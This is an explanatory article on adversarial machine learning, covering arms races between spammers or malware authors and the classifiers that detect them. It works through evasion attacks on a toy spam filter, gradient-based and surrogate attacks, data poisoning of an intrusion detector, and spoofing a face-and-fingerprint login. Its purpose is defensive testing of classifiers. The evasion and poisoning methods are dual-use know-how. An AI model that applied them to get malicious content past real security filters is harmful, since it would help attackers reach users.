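# Proactive and reactive arms races between attackers and pattern classifiers

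## What is the arms race between attackers and classifiers?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Security teams use classifiers to tell legitimate inputs from malicious ones, such as wanted email from spam, harmless files from malware (software written to do damage), ordinary network traffic from intrusions, and real faces or fingerprints from fakes. Unlike most uses of machine learning, these involve people who are trying to make the program fail. A spammer earns nothing from a message in the junk folder, so the spammer rewrites the message to get past the filter, and the filter's designer then has to change it. Researchers call this exchange an arms race. The designer is the person or team that builds, tests and repairs the classifier. In a reactive arms race, the designer repairs the classifier after each successful attack. In a proactive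 one, the designer simulates attacks and repairs the weaknesses they expose before the classifier is deployed.

### How a classifier learns, and what testing assumes

Early security systems matched inputs against signatures, fixed patterns that analysts copied from known attacks. An attacker could evade a signature by slightly changing the attack code. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes machine learning as the answer to this problem. A program that generalises from examples can catch variants that no analyst has seen, while signatures still catch known attacks quickly.

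A spam filter shows how the learning works. The designer collects emails and labels each one legitimate or spam. The program then turns every message into numbers, called features. In the simplest scheme, which Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, describe, the program builds a vocabulary from the training messages and records how often each vocabulary word occurs in a message, ignoring word order. A message becomes a list x = (x₁, …, x_d), with one entry per word. A linear classifier, one of the most basic kinds, computes a score

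g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and labels the message spam if the score is zero or more. Learning means choosing the weights w and the constant b so that the score separates the labelled examples well.

Suppose training gives "cheap" a weight of +2 and "meeting" a weight of −1, with b = −1. A message containing "cheap" once scores 2 − 1 = 1 and goes to the junk folder. If the spammer writes "che4p", which is not in the vocabulary, the score drops to −1 and the message reaches the inbox. Keeping "cheap" and adding "meeting" twice also gives a score of 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, and a human reader can still understand the advertisement after either change.

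Before any of this happens, the designer wants to know how the filter will do on new mail. The standard method is to hold back some labelled messages, train on the rest and count the errors on the part held back. In k-fold cross-validation, the designer splits the collection into k parts, holds back each part in turn and averages the k error rates. Such methods assume that the inputs in service follow the same probability distribution as the data the designer collected. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) call this assumption stationarity in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in 2014. The test result carries over when p_tr = p_ts, where p_tr is the distribution of the training examples and p_ts is that of the inputs in service.

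An attacker breaks that equality on purpose. Spam also changes as products and fashions change, but those changes are unrelated to the filter's weak points. A spammer looks for messages that the filter gets wrong and sends more of them, so p_ts shifts towards messages the filter misclassifies. A filter can therefore do very well on held-out mail and still miss most of what a competent spammer sends the following week. Biggio and colleagues also note that a tester studying ordinary drift asks whether the classifier recovers quickly after a change, while a tester considering an attacker asks which attacks the designer should counter before deployment.

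The two doctored emails above are evasion attacks, which change a malicious input so that a trained classifier labels it legitimate. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts examples into the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong rule. Poisoning is possible because many designers retrain their classifiers on data collected while the classifiers are in use, and the attacker supplies some of that data.

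Biggio, Corona and colleagues illustrate both attacks with a detector of malicious PDF files. To evade it, an attacker submits candidate files, learns which attributes trigger detection, and redesigns the malicious file without them. To poison it, the attacker adds harmless PDFs with features of malicious ones to the training set, so the retrained detector treats those features as benign. The attacker can also add malware that resembles ordinary documents, so the detector raises false alarms on legitimate files. This may be the aim if the attacker wants users to lose access to their own documents.

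### The reactive cycle

*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes the reactive arms race as a loop of four steps. First, the attacker analyses the system, for instance by working out which words a spam filter penalises. Second, the attacker devises an attack, such as writing "che4p" for "cheap". Third, the designer analyses the new messages that got through. Fourth, the designer develops a countermeasure, usually by retraining the classifier on the new samples or by adding features that expose the trick. After retraining, the filter counts "che4p" as a spam word, and probably gives it a high weight because legitimate mail hardly ever contains it. The spammer then looks for another way past the filter, and the loop repeats.

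The best-documented example of this loop in spam filtering is image spam. By the early 2000s, spammers were misspelling incriminating words and padding messages with innocent ones. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, spammers found in 2005 that they could avoid text analysis altogether by putting the message in an attached image. The body of the email could then hold random words, or bogus text chosen to mislead the filter. In the spam that Fumera and colleagues received in their own mailboxes, the share of messages with images rose from 4% between October 2004 and August 2005 to 25% between April and August 2006.

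Designers responded by computing signatures of known spam images, so that a filter could block further copies, and by using optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in a picture. Fumera and colleagues fed the extracted text to the same kind of classifier that already handled message bodies. At the error rates that matter most to a filter's designer, this cut the classifier's miss rate on spam with images by up to about half.

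Spammers then began to vary each image at random, so that no copy matched an entry in a signature database. They also covered the text with noise that people could see through but OCR software could not. Biggio and Roli note the irony that this noise resembled CAPTCHAs, the distorted puzzles that websites use to keep out spammers' own programs. Researchers responded with classifiers that used visual features of the image, rather than its text, to separate spam images from the photographs and plots that people attach to ordinary mail.

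After that, image spam faded. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007), a monthly report from the security company, shows it falling from a peak of nearly 52% of all spam in January 2007 to 37% in March, 27% in April and 16% in May. Sources disagree about why. In *Spammers Go Old School as Gimmicks Fail*, Doug Bowers, who edited Symantec's spam reports, said that spammers "gave up" as filters improved. Biggio, Corona and colleagues say the countermeasures may have played a role, but add that images took longer to generate and used more bandwidth, which limited how many messages a spammer could send.

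A third explanation is financial regulation. On 8 March 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2007) began suspending trading in penny stocks that spammers were promoting. It quoted another Symantec report, which found a 30% fall in stock-market spam and attributed it to the suspensions. If much image spam promoted stocks, the suspensions may partly explain its decline. But the SEC's own table shows that spam complaints fell from about 221,000 in December 2006 to about 164,000 in January 2007, before the suspensions began, so they cannot be the full explanation either.

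Total spam did not fall when image spam did. Symantec found it steady at around 65% of email in May 2007, and saw spammers replacing attached images with links to images. That summer spammers tried PDF attachments, which reached nearly 20% of spam and then dropped below 1% by the end of August, according to eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*. A tactic can disappear because filters blocked it, because it stopped making money, or because spammers found something cheaper, and volume figures alone are not enough to tell which happened.

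The arms race continues, with some of the same techniques. From September 2023, attackers sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) with the malicious link inside a QR code, a square barcode that a phone camera reads. Filters that examined text and links treated the code as an ordinary picture. Microsoft acknowledges, in an account of how it adapted its email filter, that "for several months" its customers received more bad email while engineers worked on the problem and attackers changed the codes' colours and layout. The company credits its improved filter with a later fall from 3 million blocked attempts a day to 200,000.

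Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counted 18.7 million QR-code attacks in March 2026, the highest monthly figure in at least a year, and 8.3 million in June. The fall followed an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools. But only about a fifth of QR-code campaigns led to Tycoon2FA sites in March, so the operation probably explains only part of the drop.

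In February 2026 a different campaign hid words in the text itself rather than in images. Microsoft (2026) found phishing emails in which the sender had split words such as "funding" with an invisible character, so the recipient saw a normal word but a program reading the underlying text found two fragments. The number of messages with such characters rose from roughly 21,000 on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day and stayed high for about three months. One defence is to render the message as a picture and run OCR on it, a tool that designers first adopted to find text hidden in images. The invisible characters also gave the campaign away, much as "che4p" does, because ordinary mail almost never contains them.

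### The proactive cycle

In the reactive loop, the designer responds only after an attack has done damage. The proactive loop also has four steps, but the designer takes all of them. In Roli and colleagues' version, the designer models the adversary, simulates an attack, evaluates its impact, and develops a countermeasure if the impact is serious enough. The designer then repeats the process on the repaired system, since a repair can introduce new weaknesses, and only afterwards deploys the classifier. To model the adversary, the designer specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

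Image spam shows how this procedure differs from merely predicting an attack. When Fumera and colleagues proposed reading images with OCR in 2006, they predicted that spammers would try to defeat it by distorting the text, probably with CAPTCHA techniques. They had not seen spammers do this, judged the issue "not of immediate concern", and left a closer study of how OCR errors affect the classifier for later work. They predicted the attack correctly but underestimated how soon it would come, because noisy images were common in the spam the same research group received between July 2006 and February 2007.

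The group then ran the missing simulation in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007). They wrote a program that imitated three kinds of noise seen in real spam, adjustable from 0% to 100%, with the text still readable to a person at 100%. They attached the resulting images to 1,779 real spam emails and ran the emails through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter that adds up the scores of many rules and labels a message spam when the total passes a threshold. One rule was an OCR module that searched images for suspicious words.

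The module caught all the spam when the images were clean, but at full noise it caught none for two of the three techniques and about 66% for the third. The complete filter, with its text classifier and internet-based checks switched on, still stopped between 75% and 90% of the spam after the module had failed, because other rules reacted to other features of the messages. Microsoft reports a similar result for the invisible characters of 2026, where layers that did not depend on detecting them flagged over 99% of the messages. The evaluation step therefore has to cover the whole system. Testing one module alone can exaggerate an attack's effect and lead the designer to spend effort on a repair that matters little. For the noisy images that still got through, Biggio and colleagues recommended a detector for obscured text, so that obscuring the text would itself count as evidence of spam.

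The proactive approach follows a broader engineering principle called security by design, which means building a system to stay secure even if the attacker learns how it works. Security by obscurity instead relies on keeping some details of the system secret. SpamAssassin can hardly rely on that, since anyone can download its rules. Biggio, Corona and colleagues allow secrets but want each one to be well justified, because a defence that depends on a secret can fail catastrophically once the secret is out. A mail provider has decent reason to think that outsiders cannot read the private messages in its training data, but much less reason to think they will never guess that its filter counts words. Researchers therefore usually assume that the simulated attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features.

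Biggio, Fumera and Roli write that anticipating attacks "typically improves security by delaying each step" of the reactive arms race, because the adversary needs more time, skill and resources to find and exploit a vulnerability. They infer that the system should stay secure for longer, with less frequent supervision or human intervention. "Typically" allows for exceptions, and delaying attacks does not make the system immune to them. The claim is also based on reasoning about the effort an attack requires, not on timings of real attackers.

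The 2013 chapter by Roli and colleagues is slightly more cautious, saying that simulation "can" improve security in this way, and it adds two qualifications. First, simulation complements the reactive cycle but does not replace it, so the designer must still collect and study real attacks after deployment. Second, simulation "does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the adversary". The simulated attacks can only be as varied as the adversary model the designer derives them from. For example, a designer who tested a text filter in 2004 against every misspelling and every padding word in the dictionary would have made it more robust, but the filter would have provided no defence in 2005, when spammers stopped sending text.

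## How can a designer simulate the attacker before deployment?

The prediction that spammers will disguise words is too vague to test a filter with until the designer specifies which words, how many, and what the spammer knows about the filter when choosing them. In 2014 Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned these decisions into a procedure. The designer describes an attack scenario, works out how it would change the data, builds training and test sets that include the attack, and evaluates the classifier on them as usual.

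Recent work still describes attackers in similar terms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to the field, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which are also the starting point of the 2014 procedure. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites the 2014 paper for its model of the attacker.

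A filter with six words is small enough to attack by hand. Its weights are pills +4, cheap +2, offer +1, winner +1, meeting −3 and thesis −1, and its constant is −2. Each feature is 1 if its word occurs in the email and 0 otherwise. As before, a score of 0 or more means spam. A spam email with only the first four words scores 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 6, well above the threshold.

### The adversary model

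Biggio, Fumera and Roli assume that the attacker is rational, so a designer who has specified the adversary model (the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability) can calculate the best attack.

To define the attacker's goal, the designer first specifies the kind of harm. An attacker may want to get malicious inputs through (an integrity violation), cause so many errors that legitimate users cannot rely on the system (an availability violation), or extract confidential information from it (a privacy violation). The attack can target a particular input or user, or any that will do. The designer then writes the goal as a quantity that the attacker maximises or minimises, such as the share of spam that reaches the inbox.

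For a single email, the attacker's natural goal is to push the score as low as possible, so that the filter is as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Biggio, Corona and colleagues simulate this attacker because, if the score were only just below 0, a designer could stop the attack by moving the threshold slightly and accepting a few more false alarms.

Knowledge has five parts:

- the training data, here the emails from which the filter learned its weights
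- the features, here the presence or absence of six words
- the learning algorithm and the kind of classifier it produces, here a linear one
- the trained parameters, here the six weights and the constant
- feedback, such as whether the spammer can send trial emails to an account behind the filter and see which ones arrive

With perfect knowledge, the attacker knows everything about the classifier that could help. A spammer who has the weights of the six-word filter gains nothing from also having the training emails or feedback, since the weights determine every score. With limited knowledge, the attacker typically knows the features and the algorithm but has to estimate the parameters. Many papers call these settings white-box and gray-box, and add a black-box setting in which the attacker knows almost nothing and learns by querying the classifier. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened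 and Augmented Predictors* (2026) uses a black-box model in which the attacker can submit any valid input but sees only the label.

Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge. An attacker has to know what the classifier is for and roughly which changes could affect it. For example, if a malware detector runs each program and monitors its behaviour, adding code that never executes will not change the result, however many queries the attacker makes.

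Few attackers have perfect knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues give the main reason to simulate one that does, which is to test a system against the worst case. If the simulated attacker knows everything and makes the best possible use of it, no attacker with the same goal and capability can do better, so the measured performance is a lower bound on the system's performance against such attackers.

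The worst case, an attacker with perfect knowledge, sometimes occurs in practice. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify an attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika as open-source software with the same parameters as the version in Gmail, so anyone who downloaded it had perfect knowledge of that component.

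A designer can settle many of these assumptions by answering concrete questions about the system. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, lists such questions, including how easily an attacker could obtain the training data or similar data, what feedback the model's users get, and how often the designer retrains the model.

Capability covers what the attacker can change. The designer specifies whether the attacker can alter training data, test data or both, and whether the attack changes the class proportions. The designer also specifies how many samples of each class the attacker controls, which features the attacker can modify, and by how much. The amount of modification, such as the number of words changed in an email, is usually the measure of attack strength.

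The limits on how the simulated attacker can change features should come from the application. In a PDF file, for example, it is hard to remove an embedded object without corrupting the file but easy to add one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues therefore let their simulated attacker increase the counts of PDF keywords but never decrease them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that methods developed for images, where an attacker can slightly change any pixel, often produce impossible inputs when researchers apply them to network traffic or programs.

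### The best attack on a linear filter

Suppose the spammer has perfect knowledge of the six-word filter and can hide or add up to n_max words in each email. Hiding a word, for example by misspelling it, turns its feature from 1 to 0. Adding a word turns its feature from 0 to 1. If x is the original email and x′ the altered one, the spammer's problem is to

minimise Σ wᵢx′ᵢ subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max.

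The first sum is the score without its constant, which the spammer cannot affect. The second counts the changed words.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli solve this with a greedy procedure, one that takes the largest available gain at each step. The spammer goes through the words in decreasing order of absolute weight. If a word has a positive weight and is in the email, the spammer hides it. If it has a negative weight and is missing, the spammer adds it. Words that are already as the spammer wants them cost nothing, and the spammer skips them. For the email that scores 6, the first steps are:

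| Changes allowed | Latest change | Score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 6 | spam |
| 1 | hide "pills" | 2 | spam |
| 2 | add "meeting" | −1 | legitimate |
| 3 | hide "cheap" | −3 | legitimate |

Two changes are enough. One is not, because the most that any single change can take off the score is 4.

The greedy choice is optimal because changes to a linear score do not interact. Hiding "pills" lowers the score by 4 whatever else is in the email, and adding "meeting" always lowers it by 3. The total reduction is therefore the sum of the separate reductions, and it is largest when the attacker makes the n_max changes that each lower the score most.

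The highest possible score is 6, for an email with all four spam words and neither of the other two words. Repeating the same arithmetic for every combination of words shows that two well-chosen changes are enough to make the filter accept any email it now labels spam.

The result depends heavily on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Suppose a second spammer can add words but not hide any, perhaps because customers search for the product by name. Adding "meeting" and "thesis" lowers the score from 6 to 2, and no other words would lower it further. The filter therefore stops this email, even though two changes are enough to evade it when the spammer can also hide words.

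The greedy rule also depends on every change doing equal harm to the sales message. If hiding a word does more harm than adding one, the spammer has to weigh each reduction in the classifier's score against the harm done, and working down the list of weights may no longer give the best attack. When features are counts instead of zeros and ones, a slightly different form of the rule still works. Biggio, Corona and colleagues found that the best attack on a linear PDF detector is to keep adding the keyword with the most helpful weight until its count reaches the permitted maximum, then move on to the next.

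A designer can run all this on lists of features without writing any spam emails, so attacking thousands of messages takes little effort. However, a list of features may not correspond to any input an attacker could use. This is a small problem for words in an email, since a spammer can write "pills" as "p1lls" and people can still read it. The problem is more serious for malware, so Nasr and colleagues changed only bytes they could alter while keeping each file valid and its malicious function intact.

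### Nonlinear classifiers

Many classifiers are not linear, so their features have no fixed weights to rank. Suppose the designer of the six-word filter notices spammers adding "meeting" to advertisements for pills, and raises the score by 3 points whenever "meeting" and "pills" both occur. Adding "meeting" to the original email now leaves the score unchanged, because the extra 3 points cancel the word's weight of −3. But once the spammer has hidden "pills", adding "meeting" still lowers the score by 3.

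A spammer who ranked the words once, at the start, would hide "pills" and "cheap" and end with a score of 0, which still counts as spam. A spammer who ranked them again after the first change would choose "meeting" second and reach −1.

The gradient does this re-ranking in general. It is the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes, calculated at the current input. For a linear classifier the gradient is simply the list of weights, and is the same everywhere, which is why one ranking was enough. For a nonlinear classifier it changes from place to place. Biggio, Corona and colleagues apply it as follows:

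1. Start from the original malicious sample x⁰ and calculate the gradient there.
2. Take a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. If the new sample differs from x⁰ by more than the permitted distance d_max, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Calculate the gradient again and repeat until the score hardly improves.

When features can take only whole values, as word counts do, the attacker cannot take a small step, so they change the feature with the largest gradient among those that can legally change, after checking that the change lowers the score. Some classifiers, such as decision trees, have no usable gradient because their output jumps between values. Biggio and Roli note that an attacker can instead attack a smoother classifier trained for the same task and try the results on the real one.

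Unlike the greedy attack on a linear filter, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best attack. For example, a filter might add 6 points if an email contains "pills", "cheap" or both. If an email contains both, hiding only one leaves the score unchanged. A search that looks one change ahead may therefore stop in this flat region, even though hiding both words would remove all 6 points. A designer would be wrong to conclude from the failed search that the filter is secure.

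Biggio, Corona and colleagues try to steer the search away from such places by adding a second term to the attacker's objective. Instead of the estimated score ĝ(x) alone, the attacker minimises

E(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where x₁ to xₙ are legitimate samples that the attacker has collected. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ and small when it is far away, and h sets how quickly it falls off. The second term therefore rewards attack samples that resemble legitimate ones, and λ sets how much this matters.

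The effect is visible in pictures of handwritten digits, where a "3" is altered so that the classifier should mistake it for a "7". With λ = 0 the score falls quickly, but the altered image hardly looks like a 7. With λ = 10 the score falls more slowly, and the image ends up as a recognisable mixture of the two digits. However, imitation can make the search miss inputs that resemble nothing legitimate but that the classifier would still have accepted. It therefore makes sense to run the attack both with and without the extra term, as in the experiments on PDF files.

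### Attacking through a surrogate

The methods so far require the classifier's parameters. An attacker who lacks them can train a surrogate, a classifier that approximates the real one. To simulate this attacker, the designer collects data from a similar source, such as spam and ordinary mail from another account, and trains a surrogate on it. The designer then uses full knowledge of the surrogate to work out the best attack on it, and sends the result to the real classifier.

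The surrogate's training data need labels. If the real classifier gives feedback, the outsider labels each sample with the classifier's answer, so the surrogate learns to copy its decisions, including its mistakes. Without feedback, the outsider uses the true labels. Biggio, Corona and colleagues found that the choice of labels made little difference for their PDF detectors, because the detectors classified nearly all the files correctly and so the two sets of labels were almost the same. Their simulated attacker had only 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the detectors, but its attacks succeeded only slightly less often than those with perfect knowledge.

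The six-word filter shows why a rough copy can be good enough. Suppose the spammer's surrogate has the weights pills +3, cheap +3, offer +1, winner +1, meeting −2 and thesis −1, with a constant of −3. Every weight has the right sign, but the surrogate overrates "cheap" and underrates "meeting". It scores the original email 5. Hiding "pills" and "cheap" lowers the score to −1, so the spammer expects the email to get through. But the real filter scores the altered email 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 and labels it spam.

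If the spammer adds one more word, "meeting", both scores fall to −3 and the email arrives. The spammer needed this extra word because they didn't know the true weights. This is a second reason to simulate attackers who push the score as low as they can, since an attack that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the real one.

An attack transfers when it is made for one classifier, the surrogate, and also works on another, the target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) finds that this happens more easily if small changes to the input have a large effect on the target's output, if the surrogate's gradient points in a similar direction to the target's, and if the surrogate is simple. Simplicity helps because a complex surrogate tends to have an irregular loss surface, where the search for an attack gets stuck. A designer should therefore not assume that an attacker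 needs a model as elaborate as the one under test.

The Gmail study measured how much an attacker gains from knowing a classifier's exact parameters. With that knowledge, Nasr and colleagues fooled Magika about 90% of the time by changing 10 bytes per file. They then trained a substitute with the same design on similar data, but from a different random starting point. Attacks made for the substitute fooled Magika only 35% of the time. When they trained more substitutes and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once, the success rate rose back towards that of the perfect-knowledge attack. Keeping the parameters secret therefore mainly increased the computation the attacker needed, and a test with only one substitute would have overstated the protection it gave.

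### Building data that contain the attack

The designer now has a way to produce attack samples and has to put them into the test in the right proportions. Biggio, Fumera and Roli describe the data with three variables. Y is the class, legitimate or malicious. A is true if the attacker has manipulated the sample and false if not. X is the list of features. The model is

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A).

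p(Y) gives the share of each class, p(A|Y) gives the share of each class that the attacker has manipulated, and p(X|Y, A) describes what samples look like given their class and whether they were manipulated. The usual stationarity assumption still holds for samples the attacker has not touched, so they look like the data the designer originally collected. The attack changes only the parts of the data model that the adversary model allows.

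To build a data set of n samples, the designer repeats the following steps n times:

1. Draw a class y from p(Y).
2. Draw a value a, true or false, from p(A|Y = y).
3. Draw a list of features x from p(X|Y = y, A = a). If there is no formula for this distribution, pick a sample at random from a pool of that type and leave it in the pool, so that it can come up again.
4. Add x to the data set with the label y.

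The pools of untouched samples come from the collected data, and the pool of manipulated samples comes from the simulated attack. The designer leaves the value of a out of the data set, since a real filter has no information about which emails a spammer has manipulated. In an evasion test, a manipulated spam email keeps the label "spam", so the designer can count it as an error if the filter lets it through.

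Suppose 60% of mail is spam and spammers have manipulated half of that spam, so p(A = true | spam) = 0.5. A test set of 10,000 emails will then contain about 4,000 legitimate emails, 3,000 ordinary spam emails and 3,000 manipulated ones. If the filter catches 95% of the ordinary spam and 20% of the manipulated spam, it catches 57.5% of spam overall. If every spammer adopts the attack, p(A = true | spam) rises to 1 and the overall detection rate drops to 20%. The designer can therefore measure how much an attack weakens the filter separately from how common the attack is.

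Training and test sets each get their own version of the model, p_tr and p_ts, and the designer runs the procedure separately for each. Biggio, Fumera and Roli work through three scenarios, two of evasion and one of poisoning:

| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint login | Network intrusion detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Get as much spam delivered as possible | Pass as a particular user | Make later intrusions look normal |
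| Knowledge | Features, type of classifier, weights | The user's identity and which traits the system checks | Features, and that the detector learns only from normal traffic |
| Capability | Hide or add up to n_max words in each spam email | Fake one of the two traits | Supply up to a share p_max of the training data |
| Training data | Unchanged | Unchanged | A share p_max consists of attack samples |
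| Test data | All spam manipulated | All impostors manipulated | Unchanged |

In the login scenario, making fake fingerprints and photographing faces is slow, so the researchers assumed that a fake matches the stored record exactly as well as the real finger or face does. This let them simulate the attack by replacing an impostor's matching score with a genuine user's score. They concede that the assumption may be too pessimistic, since actual fakes often match less well than the original.

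In some poisoning attacks, the best sample to insert next depends on what is already in the training set, including earlier attack samples. To simulate these attacks, the designer has to generate the attack samples one at a time instead of drawing them independently from a pool.

The designer may not know the attacker's goal and costs well enough to settle on one attack. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) criticize game-theoretic models for commonly assuming that each side knows what the other stands to gain. They replace the fixed values with probability distributions. In their spam example, the designer states a range for what a delivered message is worth to the spammer, for the cost of adding a word, and for how likely the spammer thinks the filter is to catch a message. A program draws one value from each range, finds the best attack for a spammer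 with those values, and repeats this 1,000 times. If adding a certain word is the best attack in 300 of the draws, the designer gives that attack a probability of 30%.

This is a more honest way to represent a designer's ignorance. In the experiment, the resulting filter made more errors as the designer's uncertainty about the spammer grew. The designer still has to list the possible manipulations in advance, and the main example allowed the spammer only to add a single word.

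### Security evaluation curves

Finally, the designer has to choose how strong to make the attack. A designer rarely knows whether a spammer will alter two words or twenty, so Biggio, Fumera and Roli repeat the whole test at increasing strengths and plot performance against strength. The result is a security evaluation curve, which at strength zero shows the result of an ordinary test. Strength might be the number of changed words for evasion, or the share of training data the attacker controls for poisoning. They stop the poisoning curve at 50% because they consider it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the data.

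Four spam emails are enough to draw a curve for the six-word filter:

| Spam words in the email | Score | After one change | After two changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pills, cheap, offer, winner | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| pills, cheap | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| pills, offer | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| cheap, offer, winner | 2 | −1 | −3 |

The filter catches all four spam messages with no attack, two after one change (a score of 0 still counts as spam), and none after two changes, so the detection rate falls from 100% to 50% to 0%. A single test would not show the designer how quickly the filter fails, since it looks perfect at strength zero and worthless at strength two.

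Testing at a single attack strength can also lead the designer to pick the wrong classifier. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers, C₁ and C₂. C₂ is more accurate when nobody attacks, but its accuracy falls faster as the attack gets stronger, until C₁ is more accurate. Which one to deploy depends on how strong real attacks are likely to be, which the designer has to judge for each application. Plotting accuracy against attack strength for both classifiers at least shows the designer how strong an attack would have to be before C₁ became the better choice.

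The curve can also reveal a faulty simulation. An attacker who may change ten words can choose to change only five, so a stronger attack should never do worse against the same classifier. If the classifier's measured performance improves as the permitted strength increases, the search for attacks is failing, and the designer should repair it before trusting the curve.

The designer should also plot a curve for the same classifier at each level of attacker knowledge. The gap between the perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge curves shows how much the classifier's security depends on keeping its details secret.

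The horizontal axis can also mislead. In spam, the number of altered words is a fair measure of what the attacker gives up, because a message with thirty altered words becomes hard to read and sells less. Nasr and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails for malware, because nobody looks at the bytes and a file with 1,000 changed bytes is as dangerous as one with 10, provided it still runs. They still plot success against bytes changed, because the plot lets them compare defences and shows how few changes can fool an unprotected model. But a curve that stays high up to 50 bytes does not mean that an attacker would find it hard to change a 51st.

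## What did simulated attacks reveal that ordinary testing missed?

In their 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues simulated attacks on the spam filter, the face and fingerprint login, and the intrusion detector. Each time, the attack gave the designer a reason to reverse a decision that ordinary testing supported. A fourth experiment, from the same university department, found a weakness in face recognition systems that update themselves. All four experiments are more than ten years old, and their classifiers are simple by today's standards. But the main finding was that equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in security, and researchers were still checking it in 2026.

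### Eight spam filters

In the spam experiment, the designer has to choose among eight candidate filters. Each is a linear filter trained by either logistic regression or a support vector machine (SVM), with a vocabulary of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. Both training methods produce a weighted sum like that of the six-word filter, but they set the weights differently.

The emails came from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 75,000 real messages. Biggio and colleagues trained each filter on the first 10,000 emails to arrive and tested it on the next 10,000, so the filters faced mail newer than their training data, as they would in real use. The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter and used the greedy attack to alter every spam email in the test set.

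A stricter threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail, so the researchers compared the filters across a range of thresholds. For each filter, they plotted the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked (the false-alarm rate). The filter's score was the area under this curve up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, which ranges from 0 for a filter that catches nothing to 0.1 for a perfect one. They left out higher false-alarm rates because losing a legitimate email does much more harm than letting a spam email through.

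With no attack, all eight filters scored about the same, so a designer relying on ordinary testing could have picked any of them. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates. Every filter's score reached zero after 30 to 50 word changes, but logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed clearly ahead until then. The designer should choose that filter, since it is no less accurate in ordinary testing.

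The filters probably differ because some spread their weights more evenly than others. Suppose two filters each have a constant of −2 and give the same spam email a score of 6. In the first filter, one word contributes 7 points and another contributes 1, so hiding the 7-point word lowers the score to −1 and the email gets through. In the second, four words contribute 2 points each. Hiding three leaves a score of 0, which still counts as spam, so the spammer has to hide all four. An ordinary test would use only the original email and record the same result for both filters.

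The range of 30 to 50 words applies to an attacker who knows all the weights and to one collection of mail from 2007. The ranking of the eight filters is more useful to a designer than the exact number of words that defeats each one.

### A login that checks two traits

Designers of biometric logins commonly believed that checking two traits was safer than checking one, because an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues tested this belief on a system that combined a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher. Each matcher compares what the user presents with the stored record and returns a similarity score. The system then calculates how much likelier the two scores would be if they came from the genuine user than if they came from an impostor. If the scores are independent within each group, this is a product of two ratios, and the system accepts the user when

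[p(fingerprint score | genuine) / p(fingerprint score | impostor)] × [p(face score | genuine) / p(face score | impostor)] ≥ t,

where t is the threshold.

Under this formula, an impostor can be accepted after faking only one trait. Suppose t is 50, and an impostor presents a perfect copy of the user's fingerprint along with their own face. The fingerprint score might be 10,000 times more likely to come from the genuine user, while the face score is 100 times more likely to come from an impostor. The product is 10,000 × 1/100 = 100, which is above t, so the system accepts the impostor even though the face doesn't match.

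To measure how often this happens, the researchers used a public set of scores from 517 people. For each person, each matcher had one genuine score and 516 impostor scores from comparisons with everyone else. The researchers fitted the rule to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. At a threshold that looked reasonable for a fairly secure application, the system accepted 90% of genuine attempts and 0.1% of impostor attempts.

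The share of impostor attempts accepted rose to 10% with a perfect replica of the victim's face and to about 70% with a perfect replica of the fingerprint. Genuine users noticed no difference because the attack doesn't change their scores. The fingerprint replica probably had a larger effect because the fingerprint matcher was better at telling people apart, so the rule treats a fingerprint match as stronger evidence.

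Biggio and colleagues concluded that, under this attack, the combined system was no more secure than either matcher alone. A designer who had chosen it for the added protection of a second trait would have to reconsider. The 10% and 70% figures assume perfect replicas, but even if only a few percent of impostors got in with one fake trait, the system would be much less secure than you would expect from its 0.1% error rate.

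### Poisoned network traffic

The intrusion detector learned what normal web traffic looked like and raised an alarm at anything sufficiently different. It represented each packet as 256 numbers, one for the frequency of each possible byte value. The classifier was a one-class SVM, which learns from examples of a single class. It measured the similarity of two packets as exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between their lists of numbers. The designer had to choose γ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. At a distance of 3, for example, the similarity is about 0.01 if γ is 0.5, and about 0.91 if γ is 0.01.

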